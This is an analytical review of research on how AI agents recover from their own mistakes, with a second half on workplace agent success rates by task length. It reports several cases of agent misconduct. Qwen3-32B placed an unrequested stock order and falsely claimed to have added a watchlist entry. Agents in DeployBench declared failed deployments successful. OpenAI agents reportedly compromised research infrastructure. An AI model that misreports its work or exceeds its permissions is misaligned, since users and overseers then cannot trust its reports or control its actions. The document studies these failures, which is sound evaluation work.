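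In SecondChance, Dokme and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology restarted 12 models from 129 such checkpoints. They scored correction (undoing the particular error) separately from finishing the task; an agent can do either without the other.

### Finding errors and checking whether a fix exists

Ten open-weight models attempted 487 tasks from three existing benchmarks. In τ²-bench, they served simulated telecom and banking customers. In BFCL, they followed scripted requests that change stored data, and in AppWorld, they operated a fictitious person's apps through code. A program then replayed all 4,568 usable runs and compared each run's changes to stored data with the benchmark's reference solution. It flagged 1,886 suspect changes, such as a wrong value or a record that shouldn't exist. The program checked successful runs too, because an agent can pass a test and still do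 something wrong along the way.

A flagged departure from the reference solution may be a legitimate alternative, so the researchers did not count every one as an error. They drew a sample balanced by error type and model size, without looking at how the agents handled the errors afterward, and had an AI model scan it for doubtful cases. Of the 129 errors they kept, 27 were reviewed individually. The other 102 rest only on the program's flag and the AI scan, so a few may not be real errors.

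Before testing any agent, the researchers also worked out whether each error could be fixed. For 57 errors, they restored the checkpoint and showed that permitted actions could undo the damage. For 15, they proved from the benchmark's code that no available operation could undo the damage. They labelled the remaining 57 unknown because they had found neither a fix nor a proof.

### One checkpoint: a share order instead of a watchlist entry

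In one BFCL run, the user asked Qwen3-32B to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist, but the agent had no watchlist function at that point. It instead ordered one Zeta share at a price of 100 and told the user it had added the stock to the watchlist.

The order counts as an error because the reference solution leaves the order book as it was. To correct it, an agent restarted from this checkpoint would have to return the order book and its counter to their original values. The trading system can mark an order as cancelled, but it has no operation that deletes one, and the counter only goes up. The researchers therefore classed the error as impossible to fix. (Many customers would be satisfied with a cancelled order, so "impossible" is a strict label here.)

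In this case the mistaken action itself made a fix impossible. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 BFCL runs state by state to see how common that is. In nine of them a fix became impossible at the mistaken action, in 14 it was still possible when the run ended, and in seven they couldn't tell. Better recovery skills would not help in the first nine, where the agent has to avoid the mistake.

### Four levels of help

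Each model continued from its checkpoints under four conditions:

- **No help:** the agent simply carries on.
- **Notice:** one sentence tells the agent that an earlier action was a mistake.
- **Location:** the message also names the action, for example the tool call that turned on roaming.
- **Repair plan:** the message explains what the action changed, gives a verified way to undo it if there is one, and covers when to involve the user.

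The ten open-weight models ran on all 129 checkpoints. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, ran only on the 75 checkpoints from τ²-bench and BFCL. The runs produced 5,760 continuations in total.

A recovery is complete only if the error is gone at the end of the run, other protected data is intact, and the agent passes the benchmark's own test of the task. In τ²-bench, which has a simulated customer, the agent must also meet the customer's request, follow company policy, make no false claims, and tell the customer about the error, though it may fix the error first.

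| Help | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice | 2.3% | 1.9% | 21% | 15% |
| Location | 2.3% | 1.7% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 10.5% | 5.0% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol had the highest rate of complete recovery in every condition, and it made 12 of the 22 complete recoveries that were made without help. Being told that there was an error, or even which action it was, barely helped most models, although they could read the whole conversation. A repair plan helped them much more. Their main difficulty seems to be working out what the mistake changed and how to undo it.

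Models also have difficulty carrying out the repair. On 18 BFCL checkpoints, the researchers gave ten models the exact tool calls that would undo the error. The models corrected it in 74 of 180 runs, compared with 48 when they had the ordinary plan.

These rates include errors that no agent can fix. On the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL checkpoints with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol with a plan corrected 81% of the errors and recovered completely from 54%. Even on these checkpoints, six of the 12 models recovered completely from fewer than 10% of the errors. Across all three benchmarks, the researchers had a working fix for 57 errors, including 12 that no model corrected in any run.

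### Finishing without fixing, and fixing without finishing

Agents passed AppWorld's test in 84 continuations but left the original error in place in 40 of them, including a duplicate payment in some runs. In a follow-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed τ²-bench's test in 36 of 54 runs without help on the fixable errors, but it corrected none of those errors.

An agent can also correct an error and still fail the task. With a repair plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 τ²-bench errors but recovered completely from none, because it failed to meet the customer's request in all ten cases. Scoring only task success would miss those ten corrections, while scoring only correction would rank it above Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which corrected three errors and recovered completely from two.

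An agent that can't repair its mistake can still report it, so that a person can step in. On the fixable τ²-bench errors without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the customer in 61% of its runs but fixed none of the errors. Asking for permission first takes extra work. In one checkpoint, GPT-6.1-sol needed 14 calls to fix the error and then report it, and 18 when a plan told it to ask first.

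Agents sometimes undid their own corrections later in a run. Among runs with a repair plan, this happened in 13 of 84 on BFCL, 4 of 58 on τ²-bench and 1 of 26 on AppWorld. In a separate control on BFCL, the researchers' software made the correction before the agent took over, and the agent undid it in 20 of 180 runs. An evaluator who checks the data right after a repair will therefore count some errors as fixed even though they return before the task ends.

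The main study has only one run for each combination of model, checkpoint and condition, and all 18 fixable τ²-bench errors come from 14 telecom tasks, so small differences between models mean little. Most agents also inherited another model's conversation, and they might respond differently to mistakes in their own.

### Another study, where agents fix half of their errors

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher rate of recovery. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 recorded runs of agents using desktop programs and websites, with 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors (52%) without outside help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks, and 32.8% on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the longest took 78.

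Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered when the agent undoes it or removes the obstacle it created, whether or not the agent finishes the task. In one run on the Delta Air Lines website, the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the site three steps later. The researchers also count unproductive behaviour, such as switching back and forth between two product pages, as an error. An agent recovers from that by choosing a product. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, nothing in the record shows that the agent had noticed its error.

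SecondChance's stricter definition of recovery explains little of the gap. If correcting the mistake were enough to count as recovery, recoveries without help would rise only from 22 to 28 out of 1,437 runs.

Unfixable errors explain more of the difference, at least for the strongest model. GPT-6.1-sol corrected 21% of all its SecondChance errors without help. In repeated runs on only the τ²-bench and BFCL errors that had been shown to be fixable, it corrected 37%, which is within the range Duan and colleagues found. But in the same repeated runs, GPT-5.5 corrected only 5%, and Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, corrected 8%.

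The choice of errors is probably the main reason for the rest of the difference. Every error in SecondChance changed stored data that somebody would have to correct. Text typed in the wrong box usually shows up on the next screen and often leaves nothing to repair, and SecondChance's screening program would never have flagged it. Duan and colleagues' search method may also have raised their figure. Two language models searched the runs and three researchers checked the results, and all of them would more easily spot an error that the agent stopped to correct than one that nobody mentioned.

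The choice of models could also matter. ReInBench's desktop runs come from three models, none of which SecondChance includes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Nobody has scored the same set of errors by both methods, so the explanation remains an inference.

Even in ReInBench, fixing only some errors was usually not enough to complete a task. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none, though easier tasks probably account for part of the first figure. Estimating how much recovery lengthens the tasks an agent can finish requires knowing how often the agent repairs errors that would otherwise ruin the task. The 52% figure is too high for this purpose because it includes harmless slips.

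To learn when a supervisor should step in, Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that remained unresolved, depending on the agent.

### Errors that surface many steps later

Two other benchmarks take errors from agents that operate a computer through its screen. For *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), Bu, Liu and colleagues built 1,216 test cases from failed OSWorld runs. They had agents take over from the original agent immediately after its mistake, or one, three or five steps later. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55% of the tasks when it took over immediately and 34% when it took over five steps later. GPT-5.1's completion rate fell from 23% to 11%. The original agent's later steps move the computer further from the goal and fill the history with work that builds on the mistake.

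This helps separate the explanations for the gap between SecondChance and ReInBench. Bu and colleagues used only errors that had led to failure and required the whole task to succeed, yet their best agents still completed the task more than half the time after an immediate takeover. So errors in short desktop tasks seem easier to recover from than wrong entries in a customer's account.

Recovery is harder in long desktop tasks. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) joined tasks into workflows, often across several applications, and took 2,250 test states from 619 failed runs. Agents took over up to 25 steps after the mistake, without being warned of it. No agent recognised more than 44% of the errors at any of the six takeover points. Even with three attempts at each, none completed more than 25.5% of the cases.

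In one example from Hu and colleagues, a user asked Kimi-K3 for his usual order from a salad restaurant. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became evident only at step 43, when the agent reported the task as complete. Across all the failures Hu and colleagues annotated, the median delay between a mistake and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps. The tested agents could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so the evidence was often gone by the time the agents needed it.

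The median delay of 17 steps is compatible with ReInBench's median recovery time of two steps because the two figures cover different errors. Hu and colleagues define the root cause of a failure as the earliest mistake that the agent did not undo, so their data exclude errors that the agent fixed, which are the only ones included in ReInBench's median.

On these tasks too, an agent that is generally competent can be poor at recovering from its own mistakes. Kimi-K3 solved 67% of tasks from a clean start in the benchmark that supplied the workflows' parts, but it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. Training can narrow the gap. After Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recorded recoveries, the share of errors it noticed rose from 20% to 35%.

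### What agents do after a failed command

A failed command at least gives the agent an error message or a timeout to work with. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 51 tasks, each of which required them to install the software behind a published research paper on a fresh machine and get it to run. The best of five models, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 51% of the tasks. Even successful runs had about six failed commands on average, compared with 13 in unsuccessful runs. The researchers sorted the agents' responses to these failures into five categories.

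| Response to a failed command | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect logs or files | 30.5% | 22.3% |
| Change the command before retrying | 22.5% | 14.1% |
| Repeat the command or keep waiting | 41.0% | 56.9% |

The remaining responses were to give up or to do something else. Agents in successful runs looked for the cause or tried something different more often than agents in failed runs, but that may not be why they succeeded, because failed runs came disproportionately from weaker models and harder tasks. The researchers sorted the responses by keywords and counted every timeout as repetition, even if the command was merely slow.

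Agents also missed problems that produced no failed command. They ended 102 of the 181 failed runs themselves, before reaching any limit, and reported success in 60 of those runs. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a small test of the paper's main component, passed it and declared the job done, although it had never installed a library that the paper's actual experiment needed. Responding better to error messages would not help with such errors. The agent would have to test what the task requires, which Wang and colleagues suggest it should work out from the paper and the code.

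### When agreement hides failure

Checkpoints also let researchers compare recovery actions, such as retrying, verifying the work so far or handing over to a new agent. They try each action several times from the same checkpoint and note which succeeds most often. They then repeat the test with fresh runs to see whether the same action, or the same set of tied actions, does best. The share of cases in which it does is called set agreement.

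*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that agreement of this kind can't distinguish good recovery from very poor recovery. Suppose two actions cost the same and succeed 90% and 80% of the time, and compare them with two that succeed 20% and 10%. If each action runs once, the possible results are as follows.

| Result | Success rates 0.9 and 0.8 | Success rates 0.2 and 0.1 |
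|---|---|---|
| Only the first action succeeds | 18% | 18% |
| Only the second action succeeds | 8% | 8% |
| Both succeed | 72% | 2% |
| Both fail | 2% | 72% |

In both cases the first action wins 18% of the time, the second wins 8% of the time, and they tie 74% of the time. Someone who sees only the winners can't tell the two cases apart. More runs don't help, because the winner is the action with more successes, and the difference in successes has the same distribution in both cases. In general, success rates of p₁ and p₂ give each action the same chance of winning as rates of 1 − p₂ and 1 − p₁.

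The problem is most severe on hard checkpoints, where every action fails and the actions tie at zero again and again. Xu and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-5.6 on 12 checkpoints from an earlier benchmark. With one run per action, the version called Luna had an agreement of 85.4%, but the actions chosen in this way succeeded only 1.4% of the time in fresh runs. In every matching comparison, all the actions had failed both times. (In more than half of the 864 runs the model broke the test's protocol, so the success rate probably understates what these models can do.)

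Agreement can also fall while recovery stays just as good. On a set of planning tasks, agreement for another version, Terra, dropped from 40% to 8% as the number of runs per action rose from one to four, because the extra runs broke ties. The chosen actions succeeded about 76% of the time throughout.

Xu and colleagues would report four quantities together, all of which researchers can calculate from runs they already have:

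- **Agreement:** how often two independent sets of runs produce the same winner or tie.
- **All-zero share:** how often every action fails in both sets.
- **Held-out success:** how often the chosen action succeeds in runs that played no part in choosing it.
- **Pooled success:** the average success rate over all the actions.

Pooled success resolves the ambiguity in the example. The pattern of winners shows that the two rates differ by 0.1, so they must be 0.9 and 0.8 if their average is 0.85, or 0.2 and 0.1 if it is 0.15.

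The 12 checkpoints come from *Recovery-Bench* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which restarted agents from failed runs at a computer's command line. GPT-5 did relatively poorly on these tasks from a clean start but markedly better when it had to recover from earlier failures. A ranking of agents on fresh tasks may therefore be a poor guide to which agent should take over a job that has already gone wrong.

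## Success rates by task length inside AI companies

Benchmark designers usually choose tasks that a program can score. AI companies also have records of the real jobs their researchers give to agents, and OpenAI and Google have published success rates by task length from such records. These jobs have no answer key or timed human attempt, so the companies have to estimate each job's outcome and length.

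### How OpenAI scored its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives success rates for January to July. A second OpenAI report with the same main title, published in November, compares March with October. The tasks are whatever people in OpenAI's research organisation asked coding agents to do. Those people include researchers and staff who build infrastructure or manage projects.

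For the September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could distort the measured success rate considerably. If 30 of 100 tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded on 32 of the other 70, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Tasks with a clear outcome, such as writing a program that either runs or crashes, are probably also more like benchmark tasks than the ones left out.

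The September success rates include tasks where a person stepped in to help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the November rates count only successes without human intervention and that OpenAI had updated its method. The two sets of figures therefore aren't directly comparable. The November method is closer to METR's, since nobody helps an agent during a METR run.

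### From March to October

The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's November figures. The other rows come from drawing METR's log-logistic curve through each month's two success rates, with each rate plotted at the midpoint of its task-length band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
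| Slope of the curve | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On these curves, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.3, because success rates improved proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The measured rate of improvement in OpenAI's agents therefore depends heavily on the success threshold.

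The 80% horizons are rough because they are much shorter than the task lengths in the bands used to calculate them. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the implied 80% horizon for March would have been 9 minutes, and it would have nearly doubled by October. The 50% horizons are steadier, as the same change would lower the March figure from 51 minutes to 43.

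In September OpenAI also announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the October curve, the unaided success rate for a task of three working days is about 17%. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because a human directs the intern and "can carry out" doesn't imply a particular success rate.

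### Differences between kinds of work

OpenAI also broke down unaided success rates by type of work for 1 August to 18 October. The figures for monitoring training runs, launching them and writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs finished models for users) come from OpenAI's summary. Those for communication, analysis and research infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The remaining two come from an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some categories may overlap.

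| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The spread in success rates across kinds of work is more than twice as large as the rise in either length band. Task length may explain some of that spread, if people tend to delegate short monitoring jobs and long coding jobs. But a manager deciding what to delegate would still learn more from this table than from any single time horizon.

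With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise even if agents don't improve at anything. If an agent's success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference-code tasks, its overall rate would rise from 30% to 47% when monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of its work and inference code made up the rest.

The mix of work at OpenAI shifted toward tasks that agents do well. In January 2026, most of the agents' output went into research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, two of the kinds of work agents do best. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they assign to agents, so its figures don't isolate the change in the agents' ability.

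Changes in what staff delegate can also hide progress. Once an agent reliably handles easy two-hour jobs, staff may start giving it harder ones, so its success rate on two-hour jobs can stay flat even as it improves. It is hard to tell which effect was stronger at OpenAI without following the same tasks over time.

### Google's chart and Anthropic's index

Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success rates by task length when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it doesn't show a trend. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reads the chart as showing 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes.

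Anthropic's measure can't be converted into a time horizon. It tracks how much work has moved to the model, whereas OpenAI's figures show how often delegated work succeeds. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimates the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

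### Naam's comparison with METR's benchmark

Naam argues that benchmark charts have misled forecasters and that records from real work should now replace them. He puts the 80% horizon at OpenAI at 16 minutes, after raising the reported figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than this, and 41 times longer than the nine minutes at Google. By his estimate, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, overstates the horizon by a factor of more than 100.

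His 16 minutes matches the 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's two October success rates. The match is weak confirmation, because those rates include no allowance for bad requests. The figures also can't be used to rank the two companies, because Naam describes only OpenAI's as adjusted.

The benchmark horizons in this comparison are extrapolated, because METR has not measured the newest models. Naam uses a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with every five points on the index. Multiplying out his ratios gives horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google.

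Using a measured horizon instead would cut the gap at OpenAI by more than half. The longest 80% horizon METR has measured, for Claude Mythos Preview, is 3 to 4 hours, which is still 11 to 15 times as long as 16 minutes. Mythos Preview is older than some models OpenAI's staff were using by October, so a like-for-like comparison would probably show a larger gap.

### How much of the gap other causes explain

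The largest known difference between METR's figures and a company's is in the human task times. METR times people who are new to the material, while a company's estimates may assume a researcher who knows the code. Naam acknowledges this and estimates that the times differ by up to a factor of ten. In a small comparison by METR, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

At those ratios, a 16-minute job for an OpenAI researcher would take one of METR's testers between 1 hour 20 minutes and 4 hours 48 minutes. Correcting by a factor of ten would cut Naam's gap at OpenAI from 33 to about 3. But the correction applies only if the company's estimates are experts' times, and OpenAI describes them only as the time a human would take. If the classifier estimates times for an ordinary competent programmer, the gap shrinks much less.

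Real work is also messier than benchmark work. METR estimates that each kind of messiness lowers success by 8 percentage points, so two extra kinds would lower it from 80% to 64% on tasks at the 80% horizon. On a curve with OpenAI's October slope, that would make the horizon about 3.4 times shorter. Together with a factor of ten for experts' times, this would account for the whole gap between the benchmark and workplace figures at OpenAI. Nobody has measured either factor on OpenAI's tasks, so this only shows that the two sets of figures could both be right.

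Impossible requests, like faulty benchmark tasks, reduce the 80% horizon proportionally much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent matches OpenAI's October curve on possible requests, but 10% of requests at every length are impossible. Its 50% horizon falls from 2 hours 13 minutes to 1 hour 35 minutes, while its 80% horizon falls from 16 minutes to 6. A classifier that wrongly fails good work has the same effect.

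Naam's adjusted figure therefore depends heavily on how many failures he attributes to the request or the tools, though he reports that the uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions. There is also a case for leaving ambiguous requests in, since people at work give vague instructions and a good colleague notices and asks what they want. But if a clarifying reply counts as an intervention, an agent loses credit for asking.

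Errors in the estimated task times probably matter less. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times about as accurately as METR's experts, and tasks are spread evenly across lengths on a logarithmic scale, a true 80% horizon of about 20 minutes would be measured as 16 minutes. The gap would be larger if the classifier is less accurate than the experts.

Even with these caveats, Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can give an agent several hours of their own work and expect correct results 80% of the time. But he goes too far in calling the benchmark charts wrong. METR has always defined task length by how long a newcomer takes, and an expert may need less than an hour for a task that takes a newcomer nine. Naam notes that METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters had both warned that benchmark times and workplace times could differ widely.

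### Is the gap growing?

A fixed gap would only delay progress in the workplace. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, workplace horizons would reach the benchmark's present level in 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicts.

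Most of the explanations for the size of the gap don't explain the slower growth. Experts' speed shortens every month's horizon by the same proportion, and so does a steady share of impossible requests if the slope of the success-rate curve stays the same, so neither would slow the growth. A change in what staff delegate could slow it, and so could a flatter curve, which OpenAI's March and October rates suggest.

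OpenAI also changed its agents' working environments during those months. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it moved work with GPT-6 Astra into more secure environments. Agents may have failed more often because their environments were new or because they lacked permissions. Four months is a short time to distinguish such disruption from a real slowdown.

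The trend also depends on the success threshold. The implied 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months from March to October, close to the four months in recent estimates of METR's trend. If that holds up, agents at OpenAI are getting better at long tasks almost as fast as expected from the benchmark, but they still fail at short tasks almost as often as before. This would support Naam's view of reliability, but not of progress in general.

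### Useful at low success rates

OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents worth using at these success rates. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. In a survey of 101 people described by The Rundown AI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells such agents. Running time doesn't measure quality, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop". But attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

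A model with a short 80% time horizon could still speed up research if staff check its results and discard the bad ones. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

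Usage records can show how often people have to step in, which jobs they trust an agent with and what happens when their instructions are vague. A benchmark of fixed, self-contained tasks can't measure these things, but it gives every model the same tasks, checks the answers against a known standard and can include work that nobody would yet delegate. Companies could combine the two methods by saving a few hundred real requests, with the files and tools each one needs, then timing some of their own staff on them and running every new model on the same set. Changes in what people delegate would then not be mistaken for changes in ability, and the staff times would show how much of Naam's gap comes from comparing experts with newcomers.
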